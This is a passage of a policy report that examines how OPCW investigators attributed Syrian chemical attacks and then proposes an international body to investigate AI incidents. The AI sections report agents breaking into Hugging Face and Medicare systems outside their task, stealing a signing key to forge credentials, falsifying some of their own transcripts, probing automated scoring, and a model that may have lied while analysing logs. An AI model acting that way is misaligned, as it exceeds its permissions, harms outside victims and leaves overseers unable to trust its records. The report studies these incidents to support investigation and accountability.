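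The investigators considered whether someone had collected contaminated fragments from an old test range. They identified one range that armed groups had come near in 2016 and early 2017, but Syria had tested the M4000 there with mustard agent, not sarin. The groups would also have had to store the fragments for years and plant them just as Syrian jets flew over the town.

The Fact-Finding Mission first heard of the 24 March attack while it was investigating Khan Shaykhun. The team thought this lack of publicity also counted against a hoax, because anyone who went to so much trouble to frame the government would be unlikely to barely mention the result.

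The argument from the closed bomb parts is the strongest, because the parts would be hard to explain as a hoax, whatever the hoaxers' motives or skill. The argument from publicity is weaker, since a hoax can go wrong. The argument about a lost stockpile is the weakest, because although the team had no evidence that Syria had lost any weapons, Syria was refusing to let it look.

The investigators identified the brigade that carried out the sarin attacks but not the people who ordered them. They wrote that such operations happen only on orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, and they found no sign of a rogue unit, but they could not establish the chain of command with enough certainty to state a finding.

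The chlorine attack was harder to attribute because chlorine is a common industrial chemical that no country makes in a distinctive way, so the team could not trace the gas to its source from the samples. A medical expert also declined to conclude with high confidence that chlorine had caused the symptoms. The team relied mainly on physical evidence and witnesses. The hole in the hospital roof was at least 50 centimetres wide, enough for the cylinder, which was about 38 centimetres wide, to pass through. Spotters had warned 15 to 20 minutes before the attack that two helicopters had left Hama airbase, and none of the government's opponents flew aircraft in the area.

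### Five reports in six years

The team has published five reports since 2020. The latest, which the OPCW (2026) released in January, concerns a chlorine attack on the town of Kafr Zeita. The table shows the delay between each attack and the report on it, in full months.

| Attack | Date of attack | Date of report | Delay (months) | Party named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah: sarin twice, chlorine once | 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | 8 April 2020 | 36 | Syrian air force |
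| Saraqib: chlorine | 4 February 2018 | 12 April 2021 | 38 | Syrian air force, under the Tiger Forces, an elite unit |
| Douma: chlorine | 7 April 2018 | 27 January 2023 | 57 | Syrian air force, under the Tiger Forces |
| Marea: mustard agent | 1 September 2015 | 22 February 2024 | 101 | Islamic State |
| Kafr Zeita: chlorine | 1 October 2016 | 21 January 2026 | 111 | Syrian air force, under the Tiger Forces |

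Syria rejected the Saraqib findings as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. Russia also dismissed the team's work.

The Marea report is some evidence against the charge that the team is one-sided. Marea was on the list of nine incidents the team published in June 2019, before it had reached any findings. But naming the Islamic State was easy, since no government defends it. A finding against a group that Western governments had supported would be stronger evidence, and the team has not made one.

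It is more persuasive that investigators sometimes declined to use material that would have strengthened the case against the Syrian government. At Ltamenah they had information that the Tiger Forces were involved in the hospital attack but considered it too poorly supported. At Kafr Zeita they received recordings said to be of the helicopter pilot talking to his base. They could not authenticate the recordings, so they did not rely on them.

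The team depended heavily on witnesses and material from opposition areas. It consulted the Syria Civil Defence, or White Helmets, a rescue organisation that Damascus accused of staging attacks. But the Syrian government caused much of this imbalance by keeping the team out of the country. The Fact-Finding Mission had written in its report on Ltamenah (OPCW (2017)) that complete and immediate access to a site gives the best chance of finding useful evidence.

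Most of the delay came before the team started work. The team spent about ten months on Ltamenah and about two years each on Douma and Kafr Zeita. The Fact-Finding Mission did not report on Kafr Zeita until 64 months after the attack, and the team did not take it up for another two years. By then witnesses had trouble remembering details. A permanent body with enough staff and the authority to start at once could have avoided much of this wait.

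Governments used force before international investigators had established responsibility. The United States fired missiles at Shayrat airbase three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack. A week after the attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets before the Fact-Finding Mission had reached the site. International investigators later blamed the Syrian government for both attacks, but their findings would have come too late to prevent the strikes if the intelligence behind them had been wrong.

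### The dispute over Douma

Douma, near Damascus, is the most disputed case. The OPCW (2023) team found that at least one helicopter left Dumayr airbase and dropped two yellow cylinders on residential buildings during a government offensive. The attack killed 43 people, according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*.

The dispute began with the earlier Fact-Finding Mission, which concluded in March 2019 that someone had probably used chlorine. Two former OPCW inspectors challenged how it had reached this conclusion. Ian Henderson, an engineer, had written an assessment, later leaked, which found that the cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Brendan Whelan objected to the treatment of the medical evidence. *‘Highly Protected’*, a TRANSCEND Media Service article that strongly supports the critics,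 describes a visit to Germany in June 2018, which Whelan joined, where toxicologists ruled out chlorine as the cause of death. The final report left the visit out of its timeline. In August 2019, Whelan asked two colleagues to join him in demanding an explanation.

The OPCW commissioned an inquiry into the leak and published the results in February 2020. The inquiry found that Henderson had not been a member of the mission and that Whelan had left the organisation before most of the analysis was done. The director-general, Fernando Arias, said both men had incomplete information and could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. He stood by the mission's conclusion. But the inquiry concerned breaches of confidentiality, so it did not settle whether the engineer or the toxicologists had been right.

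The Investigation and Identification Team then spent two years on the case and consulted experts of its own. It rejected the idea that the attack was staged, and a different toxicologist found the victims' symptoms broadly consistent with chlorine. TRANSCEND complains that the team did not identify this expert and that the OPCW has never answered the original assessment.

The physical evidence favours the team's conclusion. The Douma cylinders lacked their protective valve caps, which made it easier for the gas to escape, and were of the same type as cylinders at Saraqib and Kafr Zeita. After Assad fell in December 2024, medical workers from Douma told reporters that his government had pressed them to deny the attack. But the critics fairly complain that the Fact-Finding Mission left out the toxicologists' opinion. If the mission had described that opinion and explained why it disagreed,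 readers could have compared the arguments. The omission gave Moscow and Damascus a reason to distrust the whole investigation.

In the Kafr Zeita report, investigators also point to similarities with the attacks in Ltamenah, Saraqib and Douma, citing their own findings on those attacks as support. This is reasonable if each of those findings is sound without the others, but the findings do not add certainty merely by repeating the same conclusion.

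### What changed after Assad fell

President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. Two months later the OPCW's director-general met the new leadership in Damascus and brought a member of the team into the country for the first time, according to an OPCW (2026) progress report. The new government promised full access, and in September 2025 it gave the team documents about Kafr Zeita, the first time a Syrian government had cooperated with one of the team's investigations.

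The documents included flight records from Hama airbase for the day of the Kafr Zeita attack, which showed no helicopter leaving at the right time. Experts told the team that the Syrian air force might well have kept a chemical mission out of its official records. That is plausible, but it explains a missing flight so easily that it should be checked separately. One way is to look at the same base's records for 25 March 2017, when the team believes a helicopter left to attack the Ltamenah hospital. The explanation would be more convincing if that flight is missing too, but if it was recorded, the gap in the Kafr Zeita records would matter more.

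Witnesses, including at least five spotters, pointed to Hama airbase. The team also had better physical evidence than it had for the Ltamenah hospital, because it could examine the cylinder. Experts worked out from the damage that the cylinder hit the ground at about 120 metres a second. They simulated more than 40,000 drops and found that a helicopter could have released it from above 550 or 800 metres, depending on the helicopter's speed. An aeroplane could have done so only by flying slowly at 150 metres or less, which did not fit the witnesses' accounts. No nearby building or slope was high enough for someone to have dropped the cylinder by hand.

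Chemists had meanwhile found better ways to detect chlorine. Chlorine gas changes the fats in yellow paint into a recognisable compound, and laboratories found 21 times as much of the compound near the cylinder's neck as on its body. This suggested that the gas had flowed out of the top. The gas also strips zinc from brass, which briefly turns the metal red-brown. Photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack show this colour on the broken valve, so the team rejected the idea that someone had planted a cylinder from an earlier attack.

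In March 2026 the OPCW added a note to the report's table of cylinder markings, pointing out that industrial gas cylinders have many uses (OPCW, 2026). A manufacturer's stamp is therefore poor evidence of who turned a cylinder into a weapon.

Security and practical problems kept the team from visiting Kafr Zeita before it finished its work. Experts doubted that much evidence remained there after nine years.

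In January 2026, inspectors looking for the rest of Syria's old chemical programme visited a site near Aleppo to examine chemical containers and 75 undeclared cylinders, but war in the region then put further visits on hold (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). In May they reported dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets (AFP, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs by September (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). In October the Syrian state news agency reported that the government had handed over about 100,000 documents on the programme (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026).

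The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), which has provided information to the team, believes these discoveries strengthen the case over Ltamenah. It cites a recovered substance that it links to the sarin there, and bombs of types compatible with those in documented attacks. An OPCW comparison with the Ltamenah fragments would be better evidence.

The finds already affect the reasoning in the Ltamenah report. They show that Assad's government had kept chemical munitions it said it no longer possessed, so it had more opportunity to carry out the attacks. They also show that its statements about its stockpile were unreliable, which weakens the team's argument that nobody had stolen a bomb, because the team had cited such statements. On balance, the finds strengthen the case against the government.

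### What followed from the findings

After the Ltamenah report, Western governments pressed the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council to condemn Syria, according to AFP's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020). In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the attacks, but Syria did not comply. In April 2021, nine days after the date of the Saraqib report, the Conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the OPCW.

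This was the OPCW's first such penalty against a member, but it did Assad little harm. His government kept Russia's support, continued to refuse the team entry and never accepted the findings. Members restored Syria's rights in July 2026 because the country had a new government (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026).

Arias presented the Douma report to the Security Council in 2023, but the Council imposed no penalty, and Russia could have vetoed one. The attacks had largely stopped before the team began work, so it cannot be credited with ending them.

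The team's evidence may yet matter in court. The team passes its files to a UN body that prepares cases for prosecutors. Individuals' names are blacked out in the public reports, but member states can read them in a classified annex. Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, warned in November 2026 that Syrian prosecutors should not charge any detainee with using chemical weapons unless they can identify a specific attack and evidence (Abdulghany (2026), in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*). Prosecutors can use the team's reports to identify the attack and often the military unit, but to convict a pilot or a general, they would still have to prove that person's part in it beyond reasonable doubt.

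## Designing an investigation body for AI incidents

Chemical-weapons investigators were able to compare sarin from a bomb crater with samples from Syria's stockpile years after the attack. An AI incident leaves mostly computer records, which private companies hold and often delete within weeks. A body investigating these incidents would have to get the evidence much sooner, and would need those companies' help to do so.

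An investigation body would have to establish separately whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats these as independent findings because none implies another. In the Claude Code espionage case, for example, the system was American but the people in command were not.

### The evidence and who holds it

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show about the source | What it can show about intent | How it can fail |
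|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traces | The victim, and owners of machines the agent passed through | The route of the attack, as far back as records survive | Which files and systems the agent went for | The agent uses bystanders' machines, wipes records or plants a false address |
| Activity logs | The developer, or the company hosting the model | The model, the session and the account | What the operator asked for, and the agent's written reasoning | The company has deleted them, the agent has falsified them, or the attacker ran an open-weight model privately |
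| Cloud and payment records | Cloud companies and banks | Who rented the machines or paid for the model | Perhaps a link to an agency or a gang | The account is stolen or belongs to a shell company |
| Comparison of models | The developer, and anyone with access to the suspect model | Which model the suspect one derives from | Almost nothing | Anyone can run an open-weight model, and a thief can alter a stolen one |
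| Agent identifiers | The computer that received the request, and the register of operators | The registered operator | Almost nothing | The agent leaves the tag off, or someone steals or forges it |

Victims' own records mainly show what happened. Hugging Face, for example, traced its break-in to a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in its processing software (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why such records do not identify the culprit. The victim sees what the agent does but can't tell which account is behind it, and the company running the model, which can see the account, doesn't see what the agent does elsewhere.

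Tracing an attack to a government's server address is weak evidence that the government was responsible, because intruders can take over government machines. The Tallinn Manual, a legal experts' guide to international law on cyber operations, calls such an origin "usually insufficient evidence" for blaming the state. Intruders also erase logs. *HunterAgent* (2026) describes software that can still reconstruct the attack, provided that at least one independent record survives outside the intruder's control. Hospitals and power companies could keep such a record by copying their logs to a machine that nobody can alter from the main network.

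The developer's logs are the best evidence of intent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep the instructions an agent received, the material it read, its reasoning and its actions, along with times and account identifiers. In the Hugging Face case, the instructions told agents to attack a practice target through one specified flaw. Investigators who read those instructions could see that the attack on Hugging Face was outside the task.

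An agent's written reasoning is less reliable because it does not always match the process that produced the action, and investigators may interpret it differently. OpenAI concluded that its agents had gone to Hugging Face to steal answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, conducted an outside inquiry. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scoring worked. The difference matters for safety research, but neither explanation involves a government order.

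Logs may no longer exist when investigators ask for them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing by default. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice the Medicare break-in, so its test records could have been gone by then if it had kept them for only 30 days. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent software OpenClaw, found that some records of helper agents can expire an hour after the software creates them.

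Surviving logs may be false. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, though only in small tests that were easy to spot. Most agents write their logs to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026) proposes protecting records of messages between agents with software that computes a short code, called a hash, from the records and signs it. If anyone later changes a single character, the records no longer produce the same hash. A record that an agent falsified before the hash was computed would still pass the check. Investigators can catch some falsified records by comparing records from different places. The OpenClaw study, for example, treats an action that appears in the system's log but not in the agent's transcript as a possible sign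 of tampering.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an AI agent to the account behind it. An authority places a distinctive phrase, such as an invented reference code, where the agent will read it, and asks companies that run models to search a few minutes or hours of their logs for the phrase. A match reveals the session and the account. Because a hostile operator could remove the phrase by rewriting incoming text, the researchers also hide signals in features the agent needs for its task, such as the subject and layout of a web page. In their tests, simple phrases worked almost perfectly when the operator was not trying to evade detection. But the agent must still be running, and the method does not cover models on an attacker's own machines or companies that lie. In a dispute between governments, a company in the accused state may face pressure to lie.

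The account holder may also be innocent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials belonging to people who were not involved in the attack. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that people can hide their control of an agent behind anonymous shell companies.

To identify the model itself, researchers compare "fingerprints", features that survive when someone modifies it. *SELF* (2025) computes a fingerprint from the weights, which investigators will rarely have. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) needs only the model's outputs, and outperformed earlier methods on about 700 suspect models. Thieves can weaken methods that compare weights by heavily retraining the model, according to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026). *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) relies on how a model refuses harmful requests, which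 an attacker has reason to remove.

Even a perfect fingerprint match shows only which model acted, which is little help if anyone can download it. False matches are also a danger, since a test that wrongly matched one unrelated model in a hundred would flag about seven in a search of 700. Fingerprints would be most useful for proving a theft, for example if a company's unreleased model turned up on a foreign server.

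An agent identifier can be trusted only if the key used to sign it has stayed secret. According to OpenAI, its agents stole a signing key in July 2026 and used it to forge an administrator's credential, which the system accepted. Agents could forge another country's identifier in the same way, so a valid identifier justifies telephoning the registered operator but is weak grounds for accusing anyone.

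Incidents involving groups of agents are harder to investigate. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for trustworthy records when several companies' agents are involved, describes "attribution laundering", in which agents divide an act so that no single one was necessary for it. Investigators who ask whether the harm would have happened without each agent would then clear them all. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that an agent may have received its task from another agent, so investigators also need a record of who delegated what.

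### Facts only, or names as well

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, makes preventing accidents the only purpose of air-accident investigations and excludes assigning blame. A similar limit would make an AI body easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, and engineers would probably speak more freely to it. But a harmed government would still not know whether its rival had ordered what happened. The Syrian case shows how hard it is to add the power to name a culprit once a dispute has begun.

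The founding agreement should give the body the power to investigate who commanded an AI system, but the body need not use that power in every case. It could routinely establish whose system acted and who deployed it, and investigate command only when a government asks. The routine findings would often be enough. If they showed that a company test had gone wrong, for example, there would be little reason to suspect a state. Separate staff should investigate command, so that engineers who share records are not talking to the people who may accuse their government.

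The body should also be able to report that it found no sign that a state ordered the incident, and how thoroughly it looked, because an innocent government needs this finding more than any other.

### Whether the accused state takes part

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built may each send a representative, who can see the evidence and comment on the draft report. If the investigators reject a country's comments, that country can have them appended to the report. An AI body could give the developer's state and the host state the same rights.

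The arrangement is weakest when the country leading the investigation also caused the incident. In January 2020, Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran denied it for three days before admitting it. Iran still led the inquiry because the crash had happened on its territory.

A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17) over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people, and two separate investigations followed. A Dutch-led safety inquiry under Annex 13 concluded in October 2015 that the missile was a Buk, but did not say who had fired it. The Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine ran a criminal investigation, which in 2018 traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade. A Dutch court convicted three men in their absence in 2022.

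South Korea excluded North Korea entirely from its investigation into the sinking of the warship *Cheonan*, which killed 46 sailors in March 2010. South Korean investigators worked with experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden, and after 55 days they blamed a North Korean torpedo. North Korea asked to send its own inspectors, but the South refused.

| Inquiry | Role of the accused state | What this gained | What it lost |
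|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian airliner, 2020–21 | Iran led | Access to the wreckage, and flight recorders that a French laboratory read with foreign experts present | Canada and Ukraine rejected the final report, which blamed a missile operator's mistake |
| MH17 safety inquiry, 2014–15 | Russia took part | Technical information from the missile's Russian manufacturer | A finding about who fired, and Russia still disputed the results |
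| MH17 criminal inquiry, 2014–23 | Russia was outside and Ukraine inside | Intercepted calls from Ukraine, and evidence that stood up in court | Russian military records and the suspects themselves; Moscow called the inquiry biased |
| *Cheonan*, 2010 | North Korea was outside | A finding within two months | China and Russia did not endorse it, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack without naming North Korea |

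Letting accused states take part in investigations has secured their evidence more reliably than their acceptance of the findings. Russia, for example, joined the MH17 safety inquiry but disputed its results. Excluding the accused state worked best when investigators could already get the main evidence, such as the torpedo parts that South Korea recovered from the seabed. Investigators of an AI incident will seldom have such access, because the accused state's companies may hold the only logs. The developer's state should therefore take part but not lead. A chair from a third country would also make it harder to dismiss the body as a tool of the victim state, as Russia did when it objected to Ukraine's role.

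The METR inquiry shows how an investigation can be limited when the company under investigation sets the terms. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, and the seven questions it agreed with them excluded whether its safeguards worked and whether its planned remedies would. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting decisions.

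A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted to the forum LessWrong called the investigation's terms extremely restrictive, and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an aircraft crash. The criticism is fair, although the inquiry still produced valuable evidence. OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, let them question nine staff members and twice invited them back when they found gaps. METR also reported a different motive from the one in OpenAI's account. But a rival government would hardly accept an inquiry whose subject could edit the result.

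The researchers also had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. It made mistakes, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. An international body would need models from several developers, including at least one with no connection to the case, and a large computing budget. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing in its six days.

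### Votes, proof and secrets

If every member must agree before an investigation opens, the accused can block it, as Russia did in the Security Council. A majority vote prevents this only if the body has more than two members. Under a more useful rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, surprise "challenge" inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop them. No government requested one in the Convention's first 25 years, so the rule has not been tested in a crisis. For AI incidents, a request from the harmed government could automatically start the preservation of evidence. The investigators, not the governments, could then decide on findings by majority vote and publish any dissent.

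The chemical-weapons team's standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", would suit findings about whose system acted and who deployed it. A finding that a state ordered an attack should require stronger evidence, because the accusation could start a war. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice similarly required "fully conclusive" evidence in 2007 for charges of exceptional gravity.

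Investigators should also estimate how likely each clue would be if the accused were innocent. Suppose a spy agency would leave its own server's address behind in one attack out of ten, and one outside attacker in ten would plant the same address. Finding the address would leave the odds of guilt unchanged, just as a denial does. A dull clue that no hoaxer would think to plant, like the grease inside the Ltamenah bomb, may be much stronger evidence.

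Some of the best evidence will be secret. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) suggests that governments submit intelligence under seal, as they can in international criminal courts. It also proposes barring any claim that depends on classified evidence the accused state cannot test. That rule is fair to the accused but would exclude much of what governments know. As a compromise, investigators could use secret intelligence to decide where to look and base their findings on what they find there.

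Developers have secrets too. OpenAI, for example, allowed METR to publish only thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies prepare secure ways for investigators to examine models, such as on the company's premises. Companies could also search their own logs and hand over only the matching sessions, which would protect other customers. Investigators would then need some way to check that the companies had searched honestly.

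### Why plans for shared cyber attribution did not succeed

Experts have been proposing similar bodies for ordinary cyberattacks for more than a decade. In 2014 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggested a multilateral council to attribute and judge major attacks. In 2016 Microsoft proposed an organisation of experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Stateless Attribution*, a 2017 RAND study that Microsoft commissioned, recommended leaving governments out. It proposed a consortium of technical experts and scholars that would investigate major attacks and publish its evidence for others to criticise.

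In 2019, Milton Mueller and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology explored a network led by academics. The CyberPeace Institute opened in Geneva the same year, with support from Microsoft and others. It documents attacks and helps victims, but governments have not given it a mandate to name those responsible.

None of these plans has produced a standing attribution body with state backing. The permanent UN forum on cybersecurity that governments agreed to create in 2025 is for discussion and has no power to investigate. In October 2026, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* still listed an agreed standard of evidence among the things a working system would need.

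The governments with the best intelligence had little reason to join a shared body that investigates cyberattacks. They can already accuse a rival alone or with allies, as the United States, Britain and others did in 2018 when they blamed Russia for the destructive NotPetya attack. The body might ask for their sources or contradict them. Governments that carry out attacks had even less reason to help. The version RAND proposed would have avoided political control, but it would have had no right to demand evidence. The chemical-weapons team could build on a treaty that already banned the weapons and had a staff of inspectors. No comparable treaty bans states from breaking into each other's computers.

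Governments may have a better reason to cooperate on investigating AI accidents than on ordinary cyberattacks. A state whose laboratory has lost control of an AI system needs a credible investigator to confirm that the state did not order the harm. A state accused of an ordinary cyberattack is more often guilty, and a guilty state has no use for an investigator. This argument favours a body that starts with suspected accidents and thefts, which governments may want explained, and does not investigate espionage.

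### The few proposals for AI

Proposals for an international body to investigate AI incidents are still rare. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025) lists as an open research question how governments should respond to an AI emergency and learn the right lessons from it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a council led by the United States and China, with inspections to verify limits on AI training. The council's inspectors would track chips and check their use, which requires different skills from tracing an attack.

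METR has called for the broadest access for investigators. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. These investigations would examine companies, but an international body would need the same access. It would also have to be selective about its cases, since METR has already documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions.

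The closest proposal to a joint US-Chinese inquiry is Godek and Elmgren's plan for reviewing incidents afterwards. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline on which a government could say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that neither government has publicly endorsed the idea. "Still under investigation" would be a more useful message if the other side knew who was investigating and when to expect a result.

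### Investigating in stages

Jiang and other experts in the same US–China dialogue warn that a government may have only minutes to decide whether its rival has attacked. No investigation can finish that quickly, or even in the days a crisis usually lasts. But investigators can give leaders a reason to wait by securing the evidence at once and promising the first facts by a fixed time. The deadlines below are suggestions.

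| Stage | Deadline | What governments must provide | What companies must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | 24 hours | A legal order that takes effect as soon as another government asks | A halt to automatic deletion, copies of logs, hashes of those copies, and the model itself |
| Agree on the facts | 7 days | Engineers who may share technical details, and a joint statement | A search for the other side's account names and server addresses, and staff who can answer questions |
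| Attribute responsibility | 6 to 12 months | Interviews with officials, and comments on the draft | Full transcripts, controlled access to the model, and interviews with staff |

Evidence has to be preserved before repairs begin, because repairs destroy it. After an attack, engineers wipe and rebuild machines, as both Hugging Face and OpenAI did in July 2026. OpenAI preserved the files in the agents' outside account before removing them, and those files included the Hugging Face credentials that connected the two investigations. But it did not copy the agents' message board until 20 July, and by then agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

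A company can preserve evidence without showing it to a rival. On the first day, it could give the investigation body only a hash of its logs and keep the logs themselves. If it later learned what the other side knew and handed over altered logs, the hashes would not match, and investigators would detect the change. The company could still refuse to hand over the logs at all.

Governments also need a legal basis for acting this quickly. Under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, one member can ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while the requesting member prepares a formal request. China is not a member, so a US–China arrangement would need its own preservation rule, which should cover models as well as logs. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model after the attack, which was a sensible safety measure but left METR unable to test how the model would behave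 in a similar situation.

A week is a realistic deadline for agreeing on basic facts, since OpenAI and Hugging Face needed less than a day once they compared evidence. A joint statement could use the same fields as a warning, including the one for unknowns. It should not assign blame, and engineers from both governments should sign it.

An investigation body must be able to correct its early findings. METR first worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On its third visit it received a broader set of nearly 1,200, and it substantially revised its report. The inquiry took four weeks from agreement on its terms to publication. METR expects a full investigation of causes to take weeks or months. Establishing a state's chain of command would probably take longer, because officials have more reason than engineers to conceal what they know.

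A harmed government may still refuse to wait for the findings. The United States struck Syria three days after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, so even a report due in seven days would have come too late. The investigators should publish what they have after 24 and 72 hours, even if the two sides have agreed on only a few facts. To do that, they would need visas, security clearances and agreements with the main developers in place before an incident.

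## Testing whether a warning would be believed

Until investigators publish their first facts, a harmed government has to judge the accused state's account for itself. A state that ordered the attack could claim that an AI system acted on its own, just as a state that had lost control of one would. This claim is more plausible than it used to be, because AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026.

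The harmed government may also doubt that a company acts separately from its state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military writing about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The Chinese writers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A reader who holds this view would not be reassured to hear that the system belonged to a private laboratory.

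### Cheap talk and costly signals

In signalling theory, cheap talk is a message that takes no sacrifice to send and that the recipient cannot check. It can be useful between people who want the same outcome, but an accused government has a reason to lie. A costly signal carries more information because an honest sender will make the required sacrifice more readily than a dishonest one. The economist Michael Spence used education as an example in 1973. If able people find studying easier, employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

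Political scientists apply the same idea to states. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) distinguishes four kinds of cost by when the sender incurs them and whether that depends on what the sender does later. The last column adapts them to an AI incident.

| Kind of cost | How it works | Possible use after an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | The sender has paid and cannot recover the cost | A government shows the victim secret details of the system |
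| Tied hands | The sender pays later, and only if it breaks its word | A leader publicly denies ordering the act and faces disgrace if investigators prove otherwise |
| Instalment | The sender pays over time, whatever happens | A government accepts years of outside inspections at the laboratory |
| Reducible | The sender pays now but recovers the cost by keeping its word | A government deposits compensation, which it gets back if investigators clear it |

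Quek tested all four kinds on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war over a piece of territory, and that the threat had cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. For three of the four kinds, a cost of 10 made the threat more credible, but a cost of 2 did not. Reducible costs raised credibility even when they were low. A token gesture after an AI incident might therefore not make a warning any more credible.

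Reassurance is probably harder to convey than a threat. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, participants believed a country was hostile when it mobilised a small part of its army, but did not believe it was conciliatory even when it withdrew a large part.

An early warning is evidence of innocence because a guilty government has more to lose by giving one. It would give the victim time to stop the attack, while an innocent government mainly risks embarrassment. A warning also avoids two problems that Patell and Guest find in promises of restraint: a country may become powerful enough to ignore its promise, and its leaders' intentions may change. A warning describes something that has already happened, so later changes in power or intentions cannot make it false.

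### A worked example

Suppose a government thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a rival ordered an attack, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The table applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds by each row's first percentage and dividing by its second. The percentages in this example are illustrative.

| What the harmed government sees | Chance if guilty | Chance if innocent | New odds | Probability that the rival ordered it |
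|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare denial | 90% | 100% | 1.5 × 0.9 ÷ 1.0 = 1.35 | 57% |
| A warning before it notices the damage | 10% | 50% | 1.5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.3 | 23% |
| The same warning, followed by logs and a verified shutdown | 5% | 60% | 0.3 × 0.05 ÷ 0.6 = 0.025 | 2% |
| No early warning, although a channel was working | 90% | 50% | 1.5 × 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 2.7 | 73% |

To turn odds into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one. For example, 0.3 ÷ 1.3 is about 23 percent.

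The fall to 2 percent assumes that a guilty government that sends a false warning is no more likely than other guilty governments to produce convincing logs. This is doubtful, because a government that planned such a deception would probably have prepared the logs too. If half of such governments could produce convincing logs, the odds would fall only to 0.3 × 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 0.25, and the probability would be 20 percent. The later evidence should therefore come from someone the sender does not control, such as a cloud company in a third country that can confirm the shutdown.

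Guilty governments would also adapt. If they sent early warnings as often as innocent ones did, the warnings would not be evidence of innocence. The easiest way for them to imitate an innocent government would be to send a warning after the damage was done but before the victim had found it. Recipients should therefore give most weight to warnings that arrive in time to prevent harm.

The last row of the table shows that a channel can make an innocent government look more guilty if it stays silent. Without a channel, neither a guilty nor an innocent government could have sent a warning, so silence would leave the estimated probability of guilt at 60 percent. With a channel, silence raises it to 73 percent, even if the government did not know about the incident because the developer had not yet noticed it, as in the Medicare case.

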